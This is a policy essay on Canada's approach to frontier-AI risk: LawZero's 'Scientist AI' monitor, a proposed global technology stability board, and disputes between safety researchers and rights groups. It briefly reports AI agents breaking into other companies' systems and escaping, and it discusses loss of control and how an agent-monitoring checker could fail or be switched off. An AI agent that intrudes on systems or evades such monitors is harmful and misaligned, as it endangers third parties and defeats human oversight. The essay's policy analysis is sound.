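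Bengio's advice could backfire. The July statement carried weight because its signatories were building the systems they were worried about, and outsiders often learn of dangers from people inside the companies. If the most cautious researchers leave, less cautious people will make the decisions. But a safety team can also make a company look more careful than it is, and its work may help the company release its next model sooner. Researchers who can stop a dangerous release probably do more good by staying, while those whose managers ignore their warnings may do more elsewhere. Bengio has an interest in the matter, because his non-profit, LawZero, is an obvious place for researchers who leave to work.

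Gomez rejects putting a number on the risk of extinction. He said that a 10 percent chance is "not a mathematical result", only a "gut vibe check". He is right that nobody can measure this probability the way an insurer measures the risk of a house fire, and that a precise figure can mislead. But governments can set policy without one. If the true chance were one in a thousand, a hundredth of the figure he dismissed, the expected loss would still be about eight million lives.

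That kind of arithmetic has its own weakness, because a large enough disaster can justify almost any policy, however unlikely the disaster. It makes more sense to begin with less extreme dangers that have better evidence. Bengio does this when he says an attack that shut down a banking system would already be very serious. Agents have broken into other companies' systems, so the case for stronger controls doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk.

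### Where safety researchers and rights groups disagree

Gomez wants rules based on "the reality of the technology as it exists today". That sounds similar to the position of the rights groups that refused to take part in the 2025 consultation, but those groups wanted legal duties that would apply to companies like his. Their letter left out loss of control, the danger that worries Bengio and Krueger most.

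Slowing frontier AI would do little about the harms the letter did list, such as unfair welfare algorithms and fake sexual images of classmates, because they don't require frontier models. But better privacy law wouldn't stop a swarm of AI agents from attacking a power company. Each side can reasonably fear that the other will use up the government's limited time and money.

They also disagree about whom to trust. Safety researchers often need the labs' cooperation, because only the labs have the most capable models. Many rights groups see those labs as part of the problem, and talk of superintelligence can sound to them like advertising. Some of these groups might still support a moratorium on larger models because it would reduce demand for new AI data centres, which people marched against in Vancouver in June.

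Some measures would help both sides. An independent audit could check a model for racial bias and for the ability to write computer viruses. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents could cover wrongful arrests as well as escaped agents. The Canadian government, however, has treated the two sets of concerns differently. The main bills before Parliament in December deal with privacy, online safety and police access to data. For frontier risks, the government has mostly offered money and diplomacy.

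### Canada's money for LawZero

Solomon spoke at a conference in Montréal on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay appeared. He said the growing appetite for regulation was a "good thing". When someone asked whether AI poses an existential risk, he answered, "We take all the risks seriously." He added that such warnings weren't new and that Canada had already taken a lot of action, including $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

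A clearer answer would have been awkward for Solomon. Saying yes would have required him to explain why Canada has no law on the subject, and saying no would have contradicted Bengio, whose work he was funding that same day. His example of action was also weak, because the institute can't require a company to hand over a model for testing.

Canada and Germany, already partners in sovereign AI, will invest up to $300 million in LawZero, according to The Canadian Press. AFP reported that LawZero had been "awarded" $300 million, so it's unclear how much is guaranteed. If the two governments split it evenly, Canada will pay at most $150 million. That is three times the institute's new funding and less than a tenth of what the Canadian government committed to Cohere six weeks later.

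LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI. Companies train most AI agents to achieve goals, and an agent may find a harmful way to achieve them. Bengio wants a system that tries to understand and predict the world without goals of its own. It could check what agents do. Before an agent ran a command on another company's server, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the command if the chance was too high.

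The checker would have to be accurate, fast and cheap to run. If it wrongly blocked one action in a thousand, an agent system that takes a million actions a day would stop 1,000 times a day, and a company in a hurry might turn the checker off. The checker would also have to understand plans by agents at least as capable as the best on the market, so LawZero may have to keep pace with the frontier AI development that worries it. A system that predicts well could also help people build more powerful AI.

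Even so, this is probably the best use of Canadian money on frontier risk. LawZero could help even without a slowdown by making safety cheaper, and Bengio can attract other researchers. The two governments could improve LawZero's chances of success by requiring it to publish its safety results and let outsiders try to defeat its system. Laws or customers would still have to make companies use it.

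### A stability board for technology

In an interview with Bloomberg in mid-September, Carney proposed a global "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. In June, he had said that the American order against Anthropic's models reminded him of the 2008 financial crisis. He also warned then about relying too heavily on a few models, according to *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026).

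The G20 countries set up the FSB in 2009, after that crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from the G20 and a few other financial centres, such as Switzerland and Singapore, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. China and the United States are both members. Members look for dangers to the financial system, coordinate their rules and make decisions by consensus. They also publish a list of about 30 banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

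The FSB can't force anyone to act, and its charter creates no legal obligations, so it relies on peer review. Experts from several members examine how one country regulates its banks, or how all members have handled one problem, and the FSB publishes their findings. A bad review embarrasses a government in front of its peers and may make foreign investors and regulators more wary of its banks.

This works slowly and unevenly. In November 2026 the Financial Stability Board admitted in *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* that meaningful progress on cheaper and faster international payments, a project the G20 endorsed in 2020, would depend on national authorities. But large banks hold far more capital than they did in 2008, so a body without binding power can still contribute to a big change when its members have that power at home.

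| | In finance | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out decisions | Regulators that can fine or close a bank | Few countries have a regulator that can stop a model |
| What members compare | Capital and debts, under agreed accounting rules | Dangerous capabilities, using tests that experts dispute |
| Where the main companies are | Many countries | Mostly the United States and China |
| What companies and governments keep secret | Mostly commercial information | Commercial and military information |

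Peer review would carry over most easily, and Canada would do badly in a review because it has no safety rules specifically for frontier AI. A critical report from German, Japanese and Korean officials might help Canada's AI ministry win an argument in cabinet. A technology stability board could also list the developers whose failures would affect other countries, agree on common tests, and warn members quickly about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

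It couldn't verify a slowdown, because each government would be reporting on its own companies. Amodei's evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, could supply some of the missing information. The two proposals would therefore work better together, as long as the US government let evaluators in American labs share what they learned with foreign governments.

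Speed is another problem, because an AI board that took as long as the FSB to put its rules into effect would be of little use against a danger that Amodei expects within a year. In 2015 the FSB agreed on a rule to ensure that the largest banks could absorb heavy losses without a public bailout. Most of those banks had until 2019 to meet its first requirements, and Chinese banks had until 2025. The extra time probably made it easier for China to agree.

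The FSB has already begun some of this work. In August, its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, cautioned G20 finance ministers about frontier AI (*FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, 2026). He told the G20 that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). But the FSB is responsible only for the financial system. Carney's board would also have to deal with engineered diseases, attacks on power networks and loss of control, which belong to ministries that rarely meet.

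Von der Leyen offered to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on testing models, verification and early warning. That could be the start of a board without the United States. Its members would have few frontier developers of their own, but they could agree to buy only models that had passed a common test. Their threat to refuse other models would be more credible if they didn't depend so heavily on American ones. Trump has accepted voluntary promises from companies, which is a much smaller step than letting foreign officials review how his government supervises them.

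Solomon said in September that Carney had discussed the board with other leaders and that no single country was trying to take credit for it. Global News reported that the two men were still promoting the idea to other governments in December. Canada would have a better chance of persuading them if it first gave its own safety institute the legal power to examine a frontier model before release, which it could do without waiting for other governments to join.
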